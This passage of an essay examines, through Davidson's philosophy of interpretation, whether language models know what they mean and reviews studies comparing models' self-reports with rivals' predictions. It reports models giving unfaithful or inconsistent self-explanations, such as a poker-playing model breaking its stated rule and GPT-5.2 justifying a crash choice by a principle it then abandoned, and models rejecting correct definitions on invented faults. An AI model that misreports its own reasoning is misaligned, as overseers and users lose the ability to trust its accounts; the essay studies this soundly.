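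The results were nearly the reverse. Five of the six systems rejected between 90 and 96 per cent of the falsified definitions, but also between 62 and 84 per cent of the correct ones. The sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 37 per cent of the falsified definitions and 75 per cent of the correct ones. The average of each system's accuracy on the two sets was highest for Opus 4.6 (69 per cent) and lowest for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (56 per cent). A system that rejected every definition would average 50 per cent.

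The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print includes a definition and the question of whether "this technical definition" is correct, but omits the term. A reader given only a description of a variable that fixes a neural network's structure and training has to guess that the term is "hyperparameter". If the models received nothing more, many of their rejections may have been reasonable, but that wouldn't justify all of their explanations. For five of the six systems, at least 86 per cent of the sampled rejections of correct definitions rested on misreadings or invented faults.

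Some of the false definitions that models accepted are hardly false. The standard defines demand paging as a technique in which a computer moves pages from auxiliary storage to main storage only when it needs them. Ejaz and colleagues deleted "to main storage". Opus 4.6 accepted the shortened version but mentioned main memory in its explanation. It filled in the missing words as a charitable hearer would, which is how people normally understand one another but is a fault when checking a standard.

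People usually find recognising easier than recalling. Someone who can't define "irony", for example, may still pick the right definition from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this difference with the gap between generating and verifying answers in language models. Models that define terms well but reject good definitions would show the reverse pattern, though the missing term makes it doubtful that this experiment found any.

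### Four ways to interpret the conflict

Davidson's interpreter would treat a definition as one more thing the speaker has said, and try to make sense of it together with everything else. If the definition conflicts with the speaker's use of the word, the interpreter can conclude that the speaker has misstated her own meaning, means something non-standard, means nothing determinate, or means the usual thing and has misapplied the word.

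Suppose a model says that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. An interpreter asks it to write twenty haikus, count their syllables, and then sort other people's poems.

| What the interpreter finds | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Every middle line has eight syllables, and the model counts them as eight. It accepts other people's 5-8-5 poems and rejects their 5-7-5 ones. | By "haiku" it means a 5-8-5 poem, and its definition misstates this. |
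| Each line is too long by exactly the number of times "the" occurs in it. The model skips "the" when it counts, and sorts other poems by the same count. | It means something non-standard by "syllable", and therefore by "haiku". |
| The middle lines have anywhere from four to eleven syllables, in no discernible pattern. The model accepts a poem one time and rejects it the next. | It means nothing determinate by "haiku", except perhaps a short poem. |
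| Eighteen poems are right and two have one syllable too many. The model corrects both when it counts. | It means what the dictionary says, and made two slips. |

When the model skips "the" when counting syllables, its interpreter could say that its definition of "syllable" is true in its own idiolect, and that she was wrong to assume they both meant the same thing by the word. On this description, the model's definition and use don't conflict. She could instead say that the model means the usual thing by "syllable" but falsely believes that "the" has none. The evidence may favour neither description, as with the speaker who said "green" where her interpreter expected "blue".

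Only the model that always writes eight syllables is wrong about its own meaning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which a model playing poker stated a rule and then broke it. The rule was to raise whenever its estimated chance of winning exceeded the pot odds (the share of the pot it had to pay to stay in) by more than 0.05. In one hand its chance was 0.42 and the pot odds were 0.167, so it should have raised, but it described its hand as having "marginal strength" and did not raise. Of 218 such errors, 99.5 per cent were too cautious. An interpreter who ignored the stated rule and watched the play would have predicted the model's moves better than one who relied on the rule.

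The 2025 data are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2 per cent of its own examples, yet it failed 39 per cent of the generating tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks. This could mean that it used some words consistently in a non-standard way, or that the tasks were hard for other reasons. To find out, someone would have to look beyond the error rates and check whether its wrong answers about a concept have anything in common.

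Claude 3.5 classified 79 per cent of other people's game theory examples correctly, which it couldn't have done if words like "zero-sum game" had no settled meaning for it. It looks like the best candidate for meaning nothing determinate only because it contradicted itself on about half of its own examples, which is no better than chance. More probably, it had trouble constructing games that fit the instructions, or judged its own games by a different standard.

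In many cases, then, the model most plausibly made an ordinary mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separating competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. For example, a model may fail a test because it can't answer in the required format, even though it assigns the highest probability to the right answer. Similarly, a model's stated judgments about grammar may not match the probabilities it assigns to strings of words.

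But this explanation doesn't cover every failure. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model correctly identified what a character in a story knew 99.4 per cent of the time, but applied this knowledge correctly only 27.5 per cent. Extra help recovered some of the lost accuracy. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the model had the required knowledge all along, because the help may have supplied it.

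### How much inconsistency can the presumption survive?

People often have the opposite problem. As with "the", most English speakers use "few" and "a few" correctly, but many would struggle to explain the difference. If a friend says that few people came to her party, we assume she is disappointed. We wouldn't change our minds if she then defined "few" badly, because her use of the word is better evidence of what she means than her definition is.

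A good definition is especially weak evidence that a model knows what a word means, because its training text contains so many definitions. *CORE* (2025) asked models that had failed a mathematics exercise to describe the concept behind it, and in most cases they did so accurately. GPT-4o, for example, could state the rational root theorem but still gave its usual answer when the numerator and denominator in the problem were swapped. A recited definition may show what mathematicians mean by a term without showing how the model uses it.

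Davidson gives no figure for how much inconsistency would defeat the presumption of authority, and an error rate alone couldn't settle it. Suppose the gardener's chatbot says that "biweekly" means every two weeks. If one schedule in ten has the wrong dates, in no pattern, she can treat those as slips and keep accepting its definition. If four in ten tell her to water twice a week, and all of those are for vegetables, the chatbot departs from its definition much more often, but she can still interpret it. She should conclude that it uses "biweekly" differently for vegetables and that its definition is incomplete. If half of its schedules say twice a week and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, neither the word nor the definition will help her decide when to water.

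In the vegetable example, then, the gardener can still presume that the chatbot uses its words in a settled way, but not that it can explain them. In the last case, she can presume neither about "biweekly". But she can find that out only by comparing the word with the dates in the schedules, and to read those dates she has to keep presuming that the chatbot means Monday by "Monday".

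## Is a model a better authority on itself than another model is?

The gardener could paste her chatbot's schedules into a different chatbot and ask that one what the first means by "biweekly". If the second chatbot describes the first one's use of the word just as accurately, she has no reason to prefer the first one's explanation. Researchers use this comparison as the standard test of privileged access. They give two models the same evidence about one of them, ask both the same questions about that model, and see which answers more accurately.

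The result depends heavily on the choice of rival. An exact copy with the same transcript always ties, as in the case of two conversations running on the same weights, so that tie is uninformative. A very different model may lose because it is bad at the task, or because it relies on its own habits to predict the other model's. The most informative rival is an almost identical model, because it shares nearly all of the first model's habits.

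### Grammar and string probabilities

Linguists often ask native speakers whether a sentence sounds right, and treat the answer as evidence about rules the speakers follow but can't state. Linguists can't observe those rules directly. But if a model's weights are public, anyone can calculate its string probability for a sentence, which is how likely the model is to produce it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared string probabilities with answers to questions in 21 open models, which had between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model's preference for the first sentence, S₁, over the second, S₂, is

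ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked each model about the sentences, for instance which of the two was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured answering "1" or "2". Since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, they averaged over both orders. If prompt p₁ lists S₁ first and prompt p₂ lists it second,

ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)].

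Suppose a model is 20 times as likely to write the sentence with "are" as the one with "is", so ΔDirect is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. When the good sentence comes first, the model answers "1" with probability 0.8 and "2" with probability 0.2. When it comes second, the model answers "2" with probability 0.6 and "1" with probability 0.4. ΔMeta is the average of log 4 and log 1.5, about 0.9. Song and colleagues used the correlation between the two scores to measure whether ΔMeta tends to be high for the same pairs as ΔDirect, so the scores don't have to be equal.

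A high correlation between a model's answers and its own string probabilities would not be enough to show that the answers draw on those probabilities, because both might reflect what is good English. So they also correlated each model's answers with every other model's string probabilities, and measured how similar the string probabilities were for each pair of models. Here are invented figures for a model A, a near-twin B that differs only in its random starting weights, and an unrelated model C.

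| Whose string probabilities | Similarity to A's | Correlation with A's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.195 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.160 |

The correlation drops by 0.01 for every 0.1 drop in similarity, and A's own figure fits this pattern. Similarity can therefore account for A's advantage over C, which on its own would seem to show that A has privileged access to itself. A correlation of 0.25 in the first row would have been evidence of such access.

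The real results showed no such bonus. Song and colleagues analysed the 294 pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed. A model's answers fitted its own string probabilities no better than its similarity to itself predicted, and the answers of very similar models fitted them about as well. The result was the same among the largest models alone. They also found no advantage on an easier task, choosing the better of two words to continue a text, with 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and the random strings have no right answer, so two models can't agree on them just by both being right.

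The models answered the questions better than chance, and for those with at least 70 billion weights, direct answers about grammar were more accurate than judgments based on string probabilities. The analysis also detected that unrelated models' probabilities fitted a model's answers slightly worse than its own did, by 0.03, so it would have detected a large advantage, though it might have missed a tiny one. But the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, so the two were only weakly related.

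One reason may be that "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English. A Londoner who says "we was" may correctly answer that "we were" is better English, though that doesn't match her own speech. It would be fairer to ask a model which sentence it would be more likely to write. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who, like Barry Smith, thinks self-knowledge is easiest to explain for grammar. Smith's reason was that whether a sentence is grammatical for me depends on my own language system, but these models' judgments about grammar reflected their own system no better than they reflected a near-twin's.

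### Judging a sentence and producing it

Song and colleagues conclude that a model uses different knowledge to judge sentences than to write them. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, suggests what the two kinds of knowledge might be. He studied how stress affects a sentence's meaning. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to a friend, and gave nothing else to anyone. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

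Pasternak tested 17 models on 282 pairs of this kind, marking the stress with capitals, bold type or italics. All the models gave the right sentence the higher string probability more often than chance. When he asked them to choose between the sentences, the small models did badly, but the largest Gemma 4 model was right up to 95 per cent of the time, far more often than when he compared its string probabilities. He argues that these probabilities are a noisy measure because models seldom write a word in bold or capitals unprompted, though they have no difficulty reading one. To check this, he marked the stressed word with random symbols that no model would normally write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but less when the models had to choose.

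He therefore likens string probabilities to production and prompted judgments to comprehension, and treats both abilities as equally important parts of knowing a language. Many people understand a dialect well but can't speak it. On this view, the null result means only that models' judgments draw on comprehension, not that models are ignorant of their own grammar.

This would be less reassuring for the gardener than it is for linguists. If a chatbot explains "biweekly" using the same ability it uses to read other people's messages, it is interpreting its own schedule as a hearer would, even if it gets the meaning right. Pasternak's results don't establish that models do this. He leaves open whether introspection plays a part in their judgments and notes that the evidence against it is a null result.

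### Competing definitions of introspection

Researchers also disagree about what would count as introspection in a model. Philosophers have traditionally taken human introspection to be an immediate awareness of one's own mental states, which gives privileged access to them. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding definition: a model introspects when it correctly reports its own inner workings and those workings helped cause the report.

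They apply it to two cases. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no means of doing that, and Comșa and Shanahan think the account imitates what human writers say. In the other, Gemini had to estimate whether its sampling temperature was high or low. It judged its earlier replies to be consistent and focused, and correctly answered that the temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the replies, which led to the report.

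Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too generous. If someone takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up, you can correctly say that you have a fever. The fever caused your report, but you haven't introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

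They also ran the experiment with "crazy" and "factual" sentences, in which models judged their temperature by the style they had been asked for. In a second experiment, they had four GPT and Gemini models judge one another's sentences as well as their own. The models did no better than chance on either, and had no advantage on their own sentences.

This tie was predictable because the network never receives the setting and the other model could read the same text. The experiment illustrates well why the lighter definition is too easy to meet, but it is weak evidence about states the network computes, such as the activity for "rabbit" before the word appears.

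Under the stricter definition, no model could ever count as introspecting if a third party may run a copy of it on the same transcript, because the copy will report the same states as reliably and with the same amount of computation. The definition therefore has to specify which third parties count.

Neither definition matches what Davidson had in mind. Someone who finds a note she wrote ten years ago, and correctly works out what she meant by "the blue one", meets a definition like Comșa and Shanahan's, because her old intention caused the note and the note caused her answer. She meets it even though she is interpreting herself. The stricter definition excludes her, but it would also exclude a speaker who knows what she means without evidence if she is no more reliable than a careful observer.

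### Where models did better on themselves

The best-known positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. They trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. When they then changed a model's behaviour, the model predicted its new behaviour. They found this advantage on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones or on tasks unlike those in training.

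One reader of the forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* objected that a hypothetical question just rewords the original question. The reader compared the result to fitting two kinds of statistical model to two halves of a data set. Two linear regressions may well resemble each other more than a linear and a logistic regression do, but the reader argued that this wouldn't make linear regression introspective.

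Part of this objection is less damaging than it looks. If you ask Ana what she would say is the capital of France, she thinks about France rather than herself, but her answer is still a good guide to what she would say. A model that works out its reply and then reports its second character would be doing something similar. The point about resemblance is harder to answer. A model from another family has to learn the first model's habits from examples, whereas the first model already has them. Training both on the same facts gives them the same evidence but doesn't remove this advantage.

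Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, looked for privileged access to what happens inside a network. They trained models on three tasks:

- Describe what an internal feature responds to, for example the names of cities.
- Predict what happens when researchers replace part of the network's activations. If the model is completing "Paris is the capital of" and they insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", will it still answer "France"?
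- Predict whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B", and to what.

Each time, a model explained itself better than a model from another family did. After training, Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the effects of replacing its own activations 64 per cent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted them 54 per cent of the time. For the hints, the figures were 83 and 58 per cent. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 5 and 9 per cent on these two tasks, so it needed training to use any advantage it had.

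Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 when describing its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70 on the same features. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored lower than both small Llamas. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely a model's activations resemble those of the model it describes. This fits the pattern that Song and colleagues found for grammar, in which similarity between models helps but there is no sign that being the same model adds anything further.

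Another problem is that a model describing another's activations may draw on its own knowledge instead. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined methods that turn activations into ordinary language and found that this often happened. On factual questions, such as the currency of a country, a Llama model that saw only the original text did as well as one trained to read the activations, both averaging 64 per cent. A model describing itself already has the knowledge it is asked to describe, so it may be right without having read its activations.

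Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that models give to users, without any special training. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, perhaps about an older patient. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much the explanation helped by

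(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation was better in all five families, with gains ranging from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5.

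Some of this advantage may come from the hidden reasoning that many of the models wrote before answering, though the Gemma 3 models write none. The rest could arise because a model resembles itself more closely than a rival does. Two models may agree about one patient but give different weight to age, and each will tend to mention the factors that most affect its own answers. The rival also hadn't been trained on the first model's other answers, unlike the rival in Binder and colleagues' test. An advantage of a few points also gives little reason to trust any particular explanation. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men to spare four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to make the car swerve, which spared the women again.

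### A test in which the advantage vanished

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested self-prediction on mistakes and oddities that came up in ordinary use. For example, when a user asked Gemma 3 to explain some animation code, it misstated the range of numbers that a function called "randomNum" could return. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 tries, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The names had evidently suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't support.

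Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers questions with known answers. They would show a model one of its own transcripts and ask whether a particular change to the prompt would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 of these questions about themselves and on an equally large set about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had only the transcript and no such training, did about as well as any of them or slightly better.

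This is surprising because Li, Guo and colleagues had used the same two models for the test with hints, a narrow version of the same task. Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues didn't find it in a test with hints that used GPT-4o and Llama 3. Or a model may first have to learn roughly how it behaves, and only later learn to use information that other models lack. The first step would take longer when the questions are varied. If so, more training might give the model an advantage. But in Li, Guo and colleagues' feature task, the advantage was greatest with the least training.

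### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the model had to report | Rival | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues on language | The better sentence or word | Other models, some nearly identical | None |
| Song and colleagues on temperature | High or low sampling temperature | Other GPT and Gemini models | None |
| Binder and colleagues | Details of hypothetical replies | Another model with the same training | Yes, on simple tasks |
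| Li and colleagues | Features, effects of replaced activations, effects of hints | Other models with the same training | Yes, but a close relative tied on features |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for an answer | Models from other families, without training | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of changing the prompt | Another model with the same training | None |

Training doesn't explain the pattern. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage without any, and Karvonen and colleagues found none with a great deal.

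Resemblance between models explains much more. When researchers compared a model with a close relative on grammar, word prediction and features, the relative did about as well. The model's clearest advantages were over models from other families. Researchers could test whether resemblance explains those advantages too by repeating the test with hints on two near-twins that differ only in their random starting weights. If the twin also scored about 83 per cent, Qwen3-8B's success would not be due to access to its own states.

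The answer probably also depends on the kind of question. A model can find out how a hint affects it by working through the question again without the hint, and the effect depends on how that model itself works through it. It is much harder to work out what would have happened to a long piece of code if its names had been changed. If the model misread the names the first time, it may misread them again when it considers the change. A careful outsider who can see the mistake has a better chance of noticing what caused it.

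*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. This is a reasonable summary of all the evidence, which includes experiments that plant concepts in a model's activations. Those experiments support the conclusion better than the comparisons between models do. When Claude's verdict on "bread" changed although the transcript had not, a difference between two models could not have caused the change. All the models in the comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

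### What the comparisons imply for Davidson

Davidson's account could still be right even if every model tied with its rival on every task, because he agreed with Ryle that speakers have no special way of finding out about themselves. He held only that speakers, unlike hearers, don't have to infer what they mean. If Ana's sister has kept every message Ana ever sent, she may be as reliable as Ana about how Ana uses "biweekly", but unlike Ana, she has to work it out from the messages.

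The standard test gives both models the same evidence and measures which uses it better, so it isn't designed to detect this difference. In Doyle's terms, it measures epistemic privilege, a better chance of being right. A tie doesn't settle whether the model has a method that only it can use, or whether hearers owe its statements any deference. But a tie does count against a common practical reason for asking a model about itself, the assumption that it knows more about itself than anyone else does.

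An advantage would not show that a model knows what it means either. A system might predict that the second character of its reply will be "e" without understanding the reply. Most of the other tasks concern the causes of behaviour, and speakers can be wrong about causes, as Davidson said of the woman who believes her house is on fire. So Gemma could be wrong that the names "max" and "min" caused its mistake and still be right about what it meant by "between 2 and 9".

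String probabilities come closer to language, but they measure only which words a model is likely to write. Two speakers could be equally likely to write "We meet biweekly" and mean different things by it. So even a strong result in Song and colleagues' first experiment would have shown only that models know their own grammar, not what they mean by their words.

### An experiment on meaning

An experiment can bear on Davidson's claim only if it uses a word that two models use differently, and has a way to find out what each model means by the word without relying on that model's own explanation. "Shady" would be a suitable word, because most gardeners call a bed shady if it gets only a few hours of direct sun, but they use different cutoffs.

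Researchers could take two copies of one model and train each to sort garden beds, using only examples and never a definition. Copy A learns to call a bed shady if it gets less than three hours of sun, and copy B if it gets less than five. The copies then have nearly the same idiolect, with a known difference in one word. To check that the training has worked, the researchers have A sort 1,000 new beds. If its labels switch from "shady" to "sunny" at about three hours, that is its threshold, regardless of the threshold it gives when asked.

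They then ask both models how much sun a bed can get and still count as shady in A's sense of the word. In the standard test, both models first read the same 200 examples of A's sorting. If A is no more accurate than B, A has no privileged access to this meaning.

Testing Davidson's claim requires a different comparison, in which A gets no examples. Suppose A answers "about three hours" with nothing in its context except the question. B, also without examples, would presumably guess that A's line is at five hours, because its own is, and would need to see many of A's choices before it arrived at three. A would then know without evidence where its line is, while B would have to infer it from A's choices, which is the asymmetry between speaker and interpreter. A could show this asymmetry without being more accurate than a B that had seen enough of those choices. Since B resembles A in almost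 everything except this word, resemblance alone would not explain A's success.

Hewitt and colleagues came close to this when Gemma described its new word, which meant a one-sentence answer, without the training examples in its context. But Gemma could only read the word, not write it, and the experiment had no second model for which the same word had a different meaning.

The researchers would have to stop A from writing out any reasoning before it answers. Otherwise it could describe a few imaginary beds, sort them, and infer the line from its own choices, as Ryle thought people do. They couldn't rule out a similar process inside the network in a single step, but nobody can rule that out for Ana's brain either, and Davidson would not call such a process interpretation unless she had to rely on it as evidence. They should also repeat the experiment with many words and many lines, because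 A might answer "three hours" only because that figure appears in some gardening book.

A further step would distinguish knowledge of a current meaning from memory of an old one. The researchers train A on new examples, again without giving it a definition, until it uses four hours of sun as the cutoff for "shady". Then they ask it again what the word means. If its answer changes to four hours, the explanation depends on how A now uses the word. If its answer is still "three hours" while it labels beds with three and a half hours of sun shady, the gardener should choose her plants by its labels and ignore its definition.
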